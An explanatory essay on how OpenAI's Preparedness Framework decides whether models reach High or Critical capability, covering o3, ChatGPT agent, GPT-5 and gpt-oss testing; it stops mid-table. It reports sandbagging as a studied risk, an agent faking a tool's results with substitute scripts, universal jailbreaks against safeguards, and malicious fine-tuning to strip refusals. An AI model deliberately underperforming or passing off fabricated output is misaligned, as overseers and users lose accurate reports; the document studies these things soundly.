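# How OpenAI judges whether a model has reached its High or Critical capability thresholds

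## How the 2025 framework says a threshold should be judged

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track whether its AI models are becoming able to help cause severe harm. *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles smaller harms through other policies. The framework sets thresholds of dangerous capability, describes how staff test a new model against them, and specifies the protections each threshold requires before OpenAI releases the model or, at the upper threshold, while it is still developing it.

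OpenAI issued version 2 of the framework on 15 April 2025. Under the beta version, from December 2023, OpenAI graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). Staff had to grade each model with and without its safety measures, and OpenAI could deploy only models graded medium or below with those measures in place. Version 2 has two levels, High and Critical, and three Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer requires the grading with safety measures in place. OpenAI now calls it a "flawed approach" to rerun the same capability tests on a model with its safeguards on.

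The 2025 framework instead splits the assessment between two internal documents. The Capabilities Report covers what a model can do without its safeguards, and the Safeguards Report covers whether those safeguards are good enough. OpenAI can therefore release a model that reaches High, but only after it concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that dropping the lower grades from the scale encourages OpenAI to deploy models of medium capability with no extra safeguards. The beta version already allowed this, so the practical change is smaller than their criticism suggests. But outsiders lost a label that showed when a model was partway to High.

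### The thresholds

A model is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. It is Critical if it opens a new kind of route, one with no ready precedent. OpenAI then spells out both levels for each Tracked Category:

| Tracked Category | High | Critical | What High requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, so that they can create a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, on a par with the worst class of biological agents; or, connected to laboratory equipment, it makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish with no human intervention | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
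| Cybersecurity | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human intervention; or it devises and carries out new attack strategies from a high-level goal alone | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
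| AI self-improvement | The model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024 | The model fully automates AI research: either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Security controls |

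"Misalignment" here means that the model acts against its developers' intentions without a malicious user. In all three rows, OpenAI must halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The comparisons in these definitions determine what counts as evidence. The biological High threshold compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model could cross it while being no better than a dozen rival chatbots. OpenAI considers other companies' models only later, when it weighs how much risk remains after safeguards. The self-improvement threshold also has a baseline year, 2024, and it concerns the model's effect on a workforce, which no exam measures directly. For cybersecurity, OpenAI gives no baseline year and relies on phrases such as "reasonably hardened" targets and "operationally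 relevant" vulnerabilities. The framework doesn't specify how hard "reasonably hardened" is, so two competent testers could disagree. Only the Critical definition for self-improvement includes something like a checkable number. OpenAI's example is a leap the size of the one from its model o1 to its successor o3, made in about four weeks.

Version 2 changed some of the wording, making the Critical threshold easier to reach in cybersecurity and harder to reach in biology. In cybersecurity, the 2023 beta version required working exploits "across all software projects", which perhaps no system could ever be shown to have. Version 2 replaced that phrase with "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which applied the new definition in September 2026, describes a Critical model as one that, with suitable tools and access, can discover previously unknown flaws in a wide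 range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. In biology, a model that let anyone, trained or not, create a known weapon would have been Critical under the beta version but is High under version 2.

OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritises biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the whole biological and chemical category.

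### Which models OpenAI tests, and how

The procedure starts with scope. The framework covers a new or updated deployment if there is a "plausible chance" that it will reach a capability threshold, provided that no existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks of that threshold. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system, meaning one that acts on its own over many steps, that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use it;
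- any significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if that makes the old reports no longer reasonably applicable;
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) that turn out unexpectedly capable.

Suppose OpenAI has already written a Safeguards Report covering High capability in biology. Read literally, the proviso about existing reports means that a later model that also looks High in biology triggers the procedure only if it might be Critical in biology, or High in a category that no report covers yet. The procedure is also slightly circular, because someone has to estimate a "plausible chance" before running the tests that would inform the estimate. Under the framework, unclear cases go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG),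 a body of OpenAI leaders from across the company.

Most of this process concerns deployment. The framework covers a model still in training only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk before release. Staff then pick a suitable checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, and test it. This provision matters most for the Critical threshold, where the danger begins before release.

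The framework also covers elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a pathogen test even if it knows a lot about them. So OpenAI commits to testing at the most capable settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps), and with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may have to be trained separately for the purpose. The tests should measure what the adversary in the threat model could get out of the model, so they should change with the kind of access OpenAI plans to give. If it plans to release the weights, testers should also try training the model further, because an attacker could do the same.

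OpenAI concedes that even this falls short, because new scaffolds and prompting methods keep appearing after a release. It therefore regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score shows only that the testers didn't find it in the time they had.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among its Research Categories, which are areas it studies but has not set formal thresholds for. One potential response it names is to work from "a conservative upper bound" of the model's results. This is the closest thing in version 2 to an instruction that staff assume the worst about a capability they have not measured.

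### What a score can and cannot show

Every covered model goes through Scalable Evaluations, a set of automated tests, before deployment. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2, OpenAI explained that it needed testing that could keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of them made without a major new training run. OpenAI wants these tests to have high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses). Each test measures a proxy, something easier to test than the capability threshold itself. Each also has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance at which the model may have reached the capability threshold.

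Coggins and colleagues doubt that even this step is binding. They sort a policy's provisions by how strongly each one pushes people to act, and conclude that the framework "requests" evaluations without "demanding" any. That seems too harsh a reading of the sentence on Scalable Evaluations, which OpenAI states without exceptions. But their case rests mostly on the CEO's authority. The CEO controls the resources for the work and can decide without SAG. The board may reverse a CEO's decision, but the framework doesn't oblige it to step in if a CEO skips a test.

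A laboratory example shows the gap between an indicative threshold and a capability threshold. Biologists spend much of their time working out why experiments failed, and OpenAI tests models on that skill. Its system card for GPT-5.2 (the public document that summarises the model's safety testing) lists a test named TroubleshootingBench among the biological and chemical ones. Suppose the indicative threshold on such a test is a good human expert's score, and a model beats it. This would show that the model can diagnose faulty procedures in writing about as well as a specialist. The capability threshold concerns whether a person with basic training could use the model to produce a known biological weapon that they could not have produced with the tools of 2021. Inferring this from the score requires several assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that the novice can describe what went wrong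 well enough for the model to help, can carry out the advice by hand, can obtain the materials, and gets stuck at the kind of point the test covers.

A score below the expert bar is informative in a different way. If expert-level troubleshooting is something a novice would need from the model, then a model that lacks it probably can't supply the uplift, as long as the testers elicited it properly. OpenAI said as much a year later in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that sets out how the company meets new Californian and European rules: some evaluations can help rule a threshold out, but passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. (When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.)

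The wording of OpenAI's public findings reflects this distinction. For o3 and o4-mini, the first models launched under version 2, OpenAI reported SAG's judgment about capability, which was that neither model reached the High threshold in any category. For gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI reported that the default version "does not reach our indicative thresholds" for High. This second finding is about test scores, so it does not establish the same thing as the first.

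Deep Dives are meant to close some of the gap. They are slower and more expensive, and the framework's examples include experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, consultations with specialists, assessments by outside evaluators, and laboratory studies. A laboratory study could test the novice question almost directly by giving the model to some people, withholding it from others, and seeing who gets the procedure to work. But the framework's stated purpose for a Deep Dive is to validate the results of the Scalable Evaluations, and OpenAI doesn't promise one for every model.

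The framework does not list the tests or the indicative thresholds. OpenAI describes the biological tests in general terms, as covering five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and refers readers to its system cards for the rest. OpenAI can therefore change a test or its pass mark without revising the framework.

### What the Safety Advisory Group can decide

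Staff compile the test results, along with anything that should affect how to interpret them, into the Capabilities Report, which replaced the "Scorecard" of the beta version. SAG reviews it and decides what happens next. The framework lists three possibilities:

1. SAG determines that the model has crossed the threshold, and recommends that OpenAI put the corresponding safeguards in place and assess them, if it hasn't already.
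2. SAG determines that the model has not crossed it. If the Scalable Evaluations stayed below their indicative thresholds, SAG "may conclude" that the model is neither High nor Critical, and recommend no further action.
3. SAG recommends a Deep Dive, because it needs more evidence before it can make a recommendation.

SAG sends its recommendations to OpenAI Leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, who makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

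Because the second outcome is worded with "may", low scores permit a finding of "not crossed" but don't compel it, so SAG could distrust the tests and order a Deep Dive anyway. High scores don't compel any outcome either. The indicative thresholds inform the decision, but it also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's example of such evidence is how methodologically sound the evaluations were. Oddly, the listed outcomes don't cover the case where a model beats its indicative thresholds but SAG still believes it falls short of the capability. The natural route would be a Deep Dive followed by a finding of "not crossed", which the language about holistic judgment allows.

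There are decent reasons to write the rule this way. Test questions leak into training data, and a test can become so easy that every new model passes and the results no longer distinguish between them. Rating a model High if and only if its score exceeds the bar would turn every such flaw into a wrong verdict, and it would give developers a reason to set a lenient bar. The drawback is that an outsider who has all the scores can't work out the verdict from them. Two models with the same results could get different verdicts, and both decisions would comply with the framework.

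The list doesn't include treating a model as High because nobody can show that it isn't. Under all three outcomes, SAG either reaches a conclusion or looks for more evidence. Yet within months OpenAI was treating models as High on this basis, first with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and this became one of its main ways of handling doubt.

Treating a model as High because OpenAI could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold did not break the text of the 2025 framework, which introduces the possible outcomes with the words "These can include" and so leaves the list open. Section 4, on safeguards, also says that if a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI will start work on the matching safeguards before any formal determination. This is a weaker commitment than treating the model as High, since OpenAI could start that work and still release the model before finishing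 it, but it supports the same caution. So does the framework's admission that every elicitation result is a lower bound. If a model's true capability is probably above its measured capability, there is reason to suspect that a model measured just below the threshold has crossed it. By May 2026, OpenAI had put the practice in writing. The Frontier Governance Framework presents it as an example of a safety margin and explains that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

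If OpenAI already has safeguards for High capability in biology, calling one more model High as a precaution has fairly minor drawbacks, mostly some refusals that annoy legitimate biologists. It also spares the company the slow, expensive studies needed to settle whether the model has reached the threshold. At the Critical threshold, applying the same reasoning could stop a training programme.

Under Section 4.4, OpenAI should treat models that have reached Critical, or that it forecasts will reach it, with "extreme caution". But SAG has discretion over when to request a Deep Dive for a model whose Scalable Evaluations indicate that it may have Critical capability or may be nearing it. A score close to the Critical line does not automatically trigger a Deep Dive.

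The likely explanation is that OpenAI regarded this part of the text as provisional. It wrote in April 2025 that it had no models with Critical capability and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra, and it restated the 2025 definition as the test it was applying. Eleven days later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework when it had its first candidate for Critical.

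## o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: from "not High" to "treated as High" in biology

Between April and August 2025, OpenAI went from judging its new models below High in biology to treating them as High, mostly for reasons other than higher test scores. It released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, one day after the date on version 2 of the framework. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and both can search the web. SAG found that neither reached High in any category. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High, although it did little better than o3 on the same automated biology tests. OpenAI did the same in August with GPT-5, which outside testers found about as capable in biology as o3.

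### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI was worried about biology before the new framework existed. In February 2025 it released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, and rated it medium under the beta version. In that system card, OpenAI wrote that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the line in the near future. OpenAI (2025) repeated the passage almost word for word in the card for o3 and o4-mini, and published results from four automated biology tests:

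| Test | What the model has to do | Human baseline | Result for o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write answers on all five stages of making a biological weapon, which another model marks against an expert rubric | None given | Above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 unpublished multiple-choice questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | Average: 40% | Above the baseline, as was the much older GPT-4o |
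| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Explain how to fix 108 laboratory procedures into which the question-writers have put serious errors | 19 PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | All below 54%; only o3 with web access above 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on things that people usually learn only by doing the work | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Above 63%, below 80% |

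OpenAI ran these tests on both the models it planned to launch and helpful-only versions, which almost never refuse. The launch models refused every operational planning step in the long-form questions, so their scores on those questions don't measure ability.

OpenAI didn't say which of these human baselines, if any, was the indicative threshold. If the threshold was the experts' consensus, o3 fell short of it on both tests that had one, and "not High" follows from the scores. If it was the average human in virology, or the 80th-percentile expert in tacit knowledge, o3 had already passed it, as had several older models. In that case SAG reached its finding by judgment. The framework allows findings based on either scores or judgment.

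OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, but it considered the risk limited because such experts already know most of what they need. This is a fair reading of the High threshold, which concerns novices, but none of the four tests involved a novice. OpenAI compared its models with scientists and inferred what a novice could do with the models' help.

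The inference was also getting harder to make. OpenAI noted that the long-form questions were close to saturation, the point at which models do too well for a test to be informative. ProtocolQA had more room left, but scores were rising fast. The best score by any OpenAI model in February was 28%. In April a helpful-only o3 with web access got 43%, one point above the median scientist, or about one question out of 108.

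SAG did not find that either model was High, so OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report for either one, but it still put some protections in place.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected some of o3's successors to do so (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). OpenAI did not think it acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It had already installed early versions of its planned safeguards on o3, which it still placed below High. It conceded that its capability assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make bioweapons and cannot definitively predict misuse. It was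 still investing in laboratory studies of novices working on harmless stand-in tasks.

ChatGPT agent, which belongs to the same family as o3, came out a month later, on 17 July. It combines deep research with Operator, an OpenAI system that controls a web browser, and adds a terminal for running code. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This was the company's first precautionary designation, meaning that it applied the High label without finding that the model had reached the threshold.

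OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold and that the agent was an incremental improvement on them. Each such improvement may look minor alone, but a series of them can carry a model across the threshold. This reasoning addresses a real weakness in comparing each model only with its predecessor, since a developer could dismiss ten small steps as insignificant and never notice that the threshold had been crossed. But it doesn't show that the threshold had been crossed by July.

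The automated tests didn't show it either. On virology troubleshooting, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. On tacit knowledge, it stayed between the 80th-percentile expert and the experts' consensus. On ProtocolQA, it had the best score of any model but was still below the median scientist. OpenAI had also lowered o3's 43% score on that test after further work to exclude contamination, where a model finds the answers online instead of working them out. With that correction, no OpenAI model had matched the median scientist after all.

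The evidence that the agent could do more than o3 came from hands-on testing of a helpful-only version by eight members of SecureBio's AI group. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks but better on those that depend on finding and combining many sources, an ability they thought would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. On ten questions from World-Class Biology, a SecureBio benchmark of rare expert knowledge, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. The sample favoured the agent because SecureBio had picked questions that require searching the literature and that o3 usually gets wrong. The agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed.

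Some odd SecureBio results make the agent's true ability harder to judge. Partway through testing, the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long chains of searches and actions, and it scored below o3 on the samples tested in that state. In another task, it could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. An experienced biologist might catch this, but the novice described in the High threshold probably wouldn't, so such failures reduce the help a novice gets by more than an expert's rating of the model would suggest.

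OpenAI also ran Deep Dives with seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists, who each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model. They put its success rate at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They rated it close to a subject-matter expert on knowledge and troubleshooting questions, but weaker and less reliable on tasks that required it to act, such as using design software. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgment, partly because the model gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars, but the specialists worried more about resourceful novices who persisted.

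The specialists' verdict comes very close to the threshold without settling whether the model meets it. They were confident about uplift for graduate students with laboratory experience, who have slightly more training than the framework's novice, but unsure about uplift for novices. They were also estimating what others could do with the model rather than observing them use it.

OpenAI did test novices directly, but with the product's safeguards on. It hired contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology, and gave them hour-long written quizzes on making two biological agents, once with ordinary web search and once with ChatGPT agent as well. The average score for one biological agent was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it; for the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI concluded that the model had no large effect. This seems sound, though the larger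 difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and with fewer than 50 people in each group a moderate benefit remains possible. More importantly, because the safeguards were on, the results are evidence that they worked, but don't show how much the model would help a novice who got around them.

For the Critical threshold, biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tested whether the model could help design new threats. They rated none of their sessions Critical. The model could summarise published work on modifying threats, but they found that it gave no significant uplift beyond existing resources.

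So the agent differed from o3 mainly in how well it could gather scattered information and in how closely outsiders had examined it. OpenAI had also improved its safeguards since putting early versions of them on o3. By July it had trained the model to withhold detailed help on dangerous biology and built a two-stage filter for all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether an answer is safe to show. Staff review suspicious accounts and can ban them. The UK AI Security Institute had found seven universal attacks on early versions of the product, each a single method that reliably defeats the protections, and OpenAI had patched them.

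### GPT-5

GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI treated the reasoning model as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the sentence about lacking definitive evidence but gives a new reason for the designation. It says that the model "remains on the cusp" of the High capability, and that OpenAI was applying the designation "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable.

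This is weaker than OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT agent. In July, OpenAI suggested that a series of small steps might already have taken its models over the threshold. Read literally, its August statement placed GPT-5 just short of the threshold, but OpenAI treated the model as High anyway.

The main new evidence was TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote down laboratory procedures they had personally used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to alter at least several steps so that a model could not look it up. For each of the 52 procedures, they wrote three questions, each describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. Twelve other PhD experts took the test, and OpenAI explicitly labelled their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. The comparisons on the o3 card had no such label. The best model was gpt-5-thinking, one percentage point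 ahead of o3.

GPT-5 did not lead on the older tests. ChatGPT agent kept the top score on ProtocolQA, where every model remained below the median scientist, and o3 kept it on the tacit knowledge test. SecureBio had changed the virology test to a harder version, in which the model must select every correct answer. All the models beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on the new version.

SecureBio's own results pointed the same way. It ran each benchmark ten times:

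| SecureBio benchmark | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | None given |

The helpful-only versions of the two models scored 0.825 and 0.830 on a long task in designing viral DNA constructs. SecureBio's experts also judged them broadly similar after testing them by hand.

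It is hard to justify treating GPT-5 as High and o3 as "not High" on capability alone. Either o3 should have been designated High in April, or OpenAI designated GPT-5 High in August for reasons that had little to do with its capabilities. OpenAI's phrase about organisational readiness suggests the latter.

### The case for assuming High

OpenAI's best argument for a precautionary designation is that its tests measure only a minimum, as it acknowledges in its framework. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9%, eleven points below the ordinary version, and the helpful-only o3 scored twelve points below ordinary o3, even though a helpful-only model should show the most capability because it doesn't refuse. Refusals were rare or absent on these benchmarks, so they do not explain the gap. Perhaps the extra training that removed refusals also reduced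 the models' skill. A tester who had relied on the helpful-only versions alone would have underestimated both models.

Laboratory studies of novices would be better evidence, but they are slow. OpenAI was still investing in them in June 2025, and its releases were only weeks or months apart. A four-month study of o3 that began on its launch day would have ended after GPT-5 had replaced it.

Treating a High model as harmless is also a far worse mistake than treating a harmless model as High, because it may help someone kill thousands of people. The opposite mistake does deny legitimate biologists some useful answers. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, about 35% of what the reasoning filter flagged was not dangerous. But a company that takes its own definition of severe harm seriously should accept quite a lot of unnecessary restriction to avoid even a small risk of missing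 a High model.

Soon after version 2 appeared, one critic objected that a lower bound on a model's capabilities is the wrong measurement for a safety policy, because a developer needs to know the most a model can do to establish that it is safe to release. The critic proposed adding a safety buffer to test results. Testers would conservatively estimate how much a score might rise with better elicitation or better tests, add that amount to the result, and compare the total with the threshold. A buffer would also let a company test earlier and less often, without rushing evaluations before each launch, because a model well below the threshold would stay below it even after some improvement.

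The precautionary designation partly addresses the risk that a score understates a model's ability. Once OpenAI treats a model as High, the safeguards are already on, so an understated score no longer matters much as long as the model's true ability falls within the High range. In effect, OpenAI has added a buffer to the score large enough to reach the threshold.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the buffer is, and OpenAI applied it unevenly. A fixed margin that covered GPT-5 in August would almost certainly have covered o3 in April, because the two were nearly level. OpenAI called both "on the cusp". If being on the cusp is enough for the designation, deep research should have received something like it in February. Otherwise, OpenAI needed a further reason to designate GPT-5, and the one it gave was about its own preparation. Without a stated margin, the designation depends on OpenAI's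 judgment at each launch.

Treating a model as High also doesn't settle whether it might be Critical. To rule that out, OpenAI still needed an upper bound on the model's capability, but its evidence was that the Signature Science experts rated no session with ChatGPT agent Critical, which is another lower bound.

### What a decisive study would be worth

A simple hypothetical calculation shows why a company in OpenAI's position might treat a model as High by default and then never get around to replacing that default with a finding. Let p be the probability that the model really is High, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and S the burden of the safeguards, including refusals that annoy honest users. Releasing the model without safeguards has an expected harm of p × H, while releasing it with them imposes the burden S whether or not they were necessary. Treating the model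 as High therefore makes sense whenever p × H is greater than S.

Suppose p = 0.2, H = 20 and S = 1. The expected loss is 4 without safeguards and 1 under the default, so the default is better even though the model is probably not High. With the same H and S, it is better whenever p is above 0.05.

Now suppose the company could buy a study that always gives the right answer before launch. It would then pay for safeguards only when the model was High, at an average cost of p × S, or 0.2. Compared with the default, the study saves S − p × S = (1 − p) × S, or 0.8. The company should pay at most that much for the study, including the cost of any delay. A real laboratory trial, with a limited number of participants and an ambiguous result, would be worth less.

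The same arithmetic at other probabilities, with H and S unchanged:

| Probability that the model is High | Expected cost without safeguards | Cost of the default | Most a perfect study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 0.50 |

The study is most valuable at 5%, where the company would otherwise be indifferent between applying safeguards and not. Above 5%, the company will apply safeguards anyway, so the study can change its decision only by clearing the model. The more dangerous the model looks, the less likely that is, and the less valuable the study becomes. The size of the harm, H, no longer appears in the formula, because the study's only benefit to a company already applying safeguards is the chance to avoid S.

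Safeguards that a company can reuse make S smaller. OpenAI anticipated this when it wrote in its framework that most deployments may need few new safeguards beyond those already in place. Within weeks of launching ChatGPT agent, it reused the agent's filtering models for GPT-5 without testing them further. If S falls from 1 to 0.25 in the example, the precautionary default is the better choice at any probability above 1.25%, and at p = 0.2 the perfect study is worth only 0.2, which makes it harder to justify.

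S doesn't fall to zero, because wrongly blocked answers recur with every model and increase with the number of users, and new ways of reaching a model require new work. GPT-5 was the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, the interface that lets other companies build products on its models. For the API, OpenAI gave developers a way to label their individual users so that OpenAI could act against a malicious one, and paid 19 biologists to spend about 380 hours looking for ways past the protections.

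The calculation could also explain the difference between April and August, though OpenAI has not explained it this way. In April OpenAI had only early versions of the safeguards, so treating o3 as High might have meant delaying it until they were stronger. By August SAG had already accepted an improved set for ChatGPT agent. If S fell that much, a company could reasonably default to High for GPT-5 and not for o3 while believing the two models were equally likely to be High.

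This is sensible as a practical decision, but it fits poorly with the framework's structure, which keeps the Capabilities Report separate from the Safeguards Report. A judgment about what a model can do should therefore not depend on how well OpenAI can protect people from it. If a model gets the High label once safeguards are easy to put in place, the label reflects the safeguards as well as the model. An outsider who saw "not High" in April and "treated as High" in August would naturally conclude that OpenAI's models had become more dangerous in biology, but the published scores give little support for that.

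The example considers only OpenAI, but a study of whether novices can make a known pathogen with a chatbot's help would also be useful to governments, companies that sell synthetic DNA, and developers with weaker safeguards or none. OpenAI's S doesn't include those benefits, which is probably the best reason to think that a company deciding for itself will do too few such studies.

### Whether the default avoids a finding

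A more suspicious view is that "treating as High" lets a company avoid saying what it believes. Anthropic took a similar step in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of protections in its safety policy, because it "could not rule out the need" for them. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one treated as if it had, and whether the wording meant Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment.

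In OpenAI's case, the suspicion is weak in one respect. Its framework requires safeguards, a SAG review, and a public account of the protections for a High model, and OpenAI did all three for both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A company trying to avoid these obligations would do better to announce that its model was not High, as OpenAI could plausibly have done for GPT-5 based on the scores it published. Treating the models as High by default was the more demanding choice. It was also accurate, since OpenAI did not know whether its models were High and said so.

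The suspicion is more justified when it concerns what outsiders can learn. "No definitive evidence" is compatible with either a 5% or an 80% chance that the model is High, and a government deciding how urgently to tighten controls on dangerous materials would want to know which. If OpenAI had declared GPT-5 "not High" and a laboratory study later showed large gains for novices, everyone could see that its tests had missed something. No later result could prove a precautionary designation wrong, which over several years makes it difficult to tell whether OpenAI is any good at making these judgments.

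The framework also sets no date for reviewing a precautionary designation and no standard of evidence for ending one. In 2026 OpenAI continued to treat new models as High in biology, including GPT-5.5 and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the model of that name. As long as safeguards are a small burden and the company can't rule the capability out, it has little reason of its own to stop. OpenAI could make a modest improvement by publishing its estimate of p with each designation, even as a rough range. This would take almost no effort and would let outsiders check the estimate against the laboratory studies when results come out.

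## gpt-oss: testing an open-weight model instead of assuming the worst

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, text-only reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, modify and run on their own hardware. OpenAI was unsure whether GPT-5 had reached High capability in biology, so it treated the model as though it had. For gpt-oss, it tried to determine this before release, and SAG concluded that the larger model had not reached High.

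### Why assuming High didn't suit open weights

OpenAI's framework describes three ways to stop malicious users. The model can refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to get around its refusals, OpenAI can monitor for misuse, and it can limit access to people it trusts. Monitoring and limited access stop working once the weights are public, because OpenAI can't see conversations on someone else's computer and has no account to ban. Refusals also become much weaker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers can undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) or remove the code that blocks harmful uses. The framework also requires security controls for a High model, but these make little sense when OpenAI is giving the weights away.

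Treating gpt-oss as High could therefore have meant not releasing it. In the earlier example, the burden S would then have been the whole value of the release, so a test that might show the model was below High was worth far more than it was for GPT-5.

A mistake would also have been permanent. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company can't add protections or revoke access once attackers have the weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in July that the models needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

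### How OpenAI played the attacker

The default version of gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High, but an attacker has no reason to use the default version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI built the kind of model a capable attacker might make, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI did not release either version.

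OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. For the training, the researchers used OpenAI's internal methods, which few outsiders could match.

OpenAI left out AI self-improvement because its researchers thought gpt-oss was far from High in that category and unlikely to get there with a little extra training. The model had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks, and it did no better than o3 and o4-mini on OpenAI's tests in this category.

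Malicious fine-tuning served the purpose the framework gives to a Deep Dive, although it is narrower than a laboratory study. The researchers mostly ran the same kinds of automated test on a stronger version of the model. This reduces the risk that testers failed to draw out what the model can do, but the scores still don't show what a novice could achieve with it, because no novices took part.

### The scores and SAG's conclusion

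The main comparison was with a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse, except in cybersecurity, where ordinary o3 hardly ever refused. These were the results for the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b:

| Test | Human comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Experts: about 20% | Above | Slightly worse |
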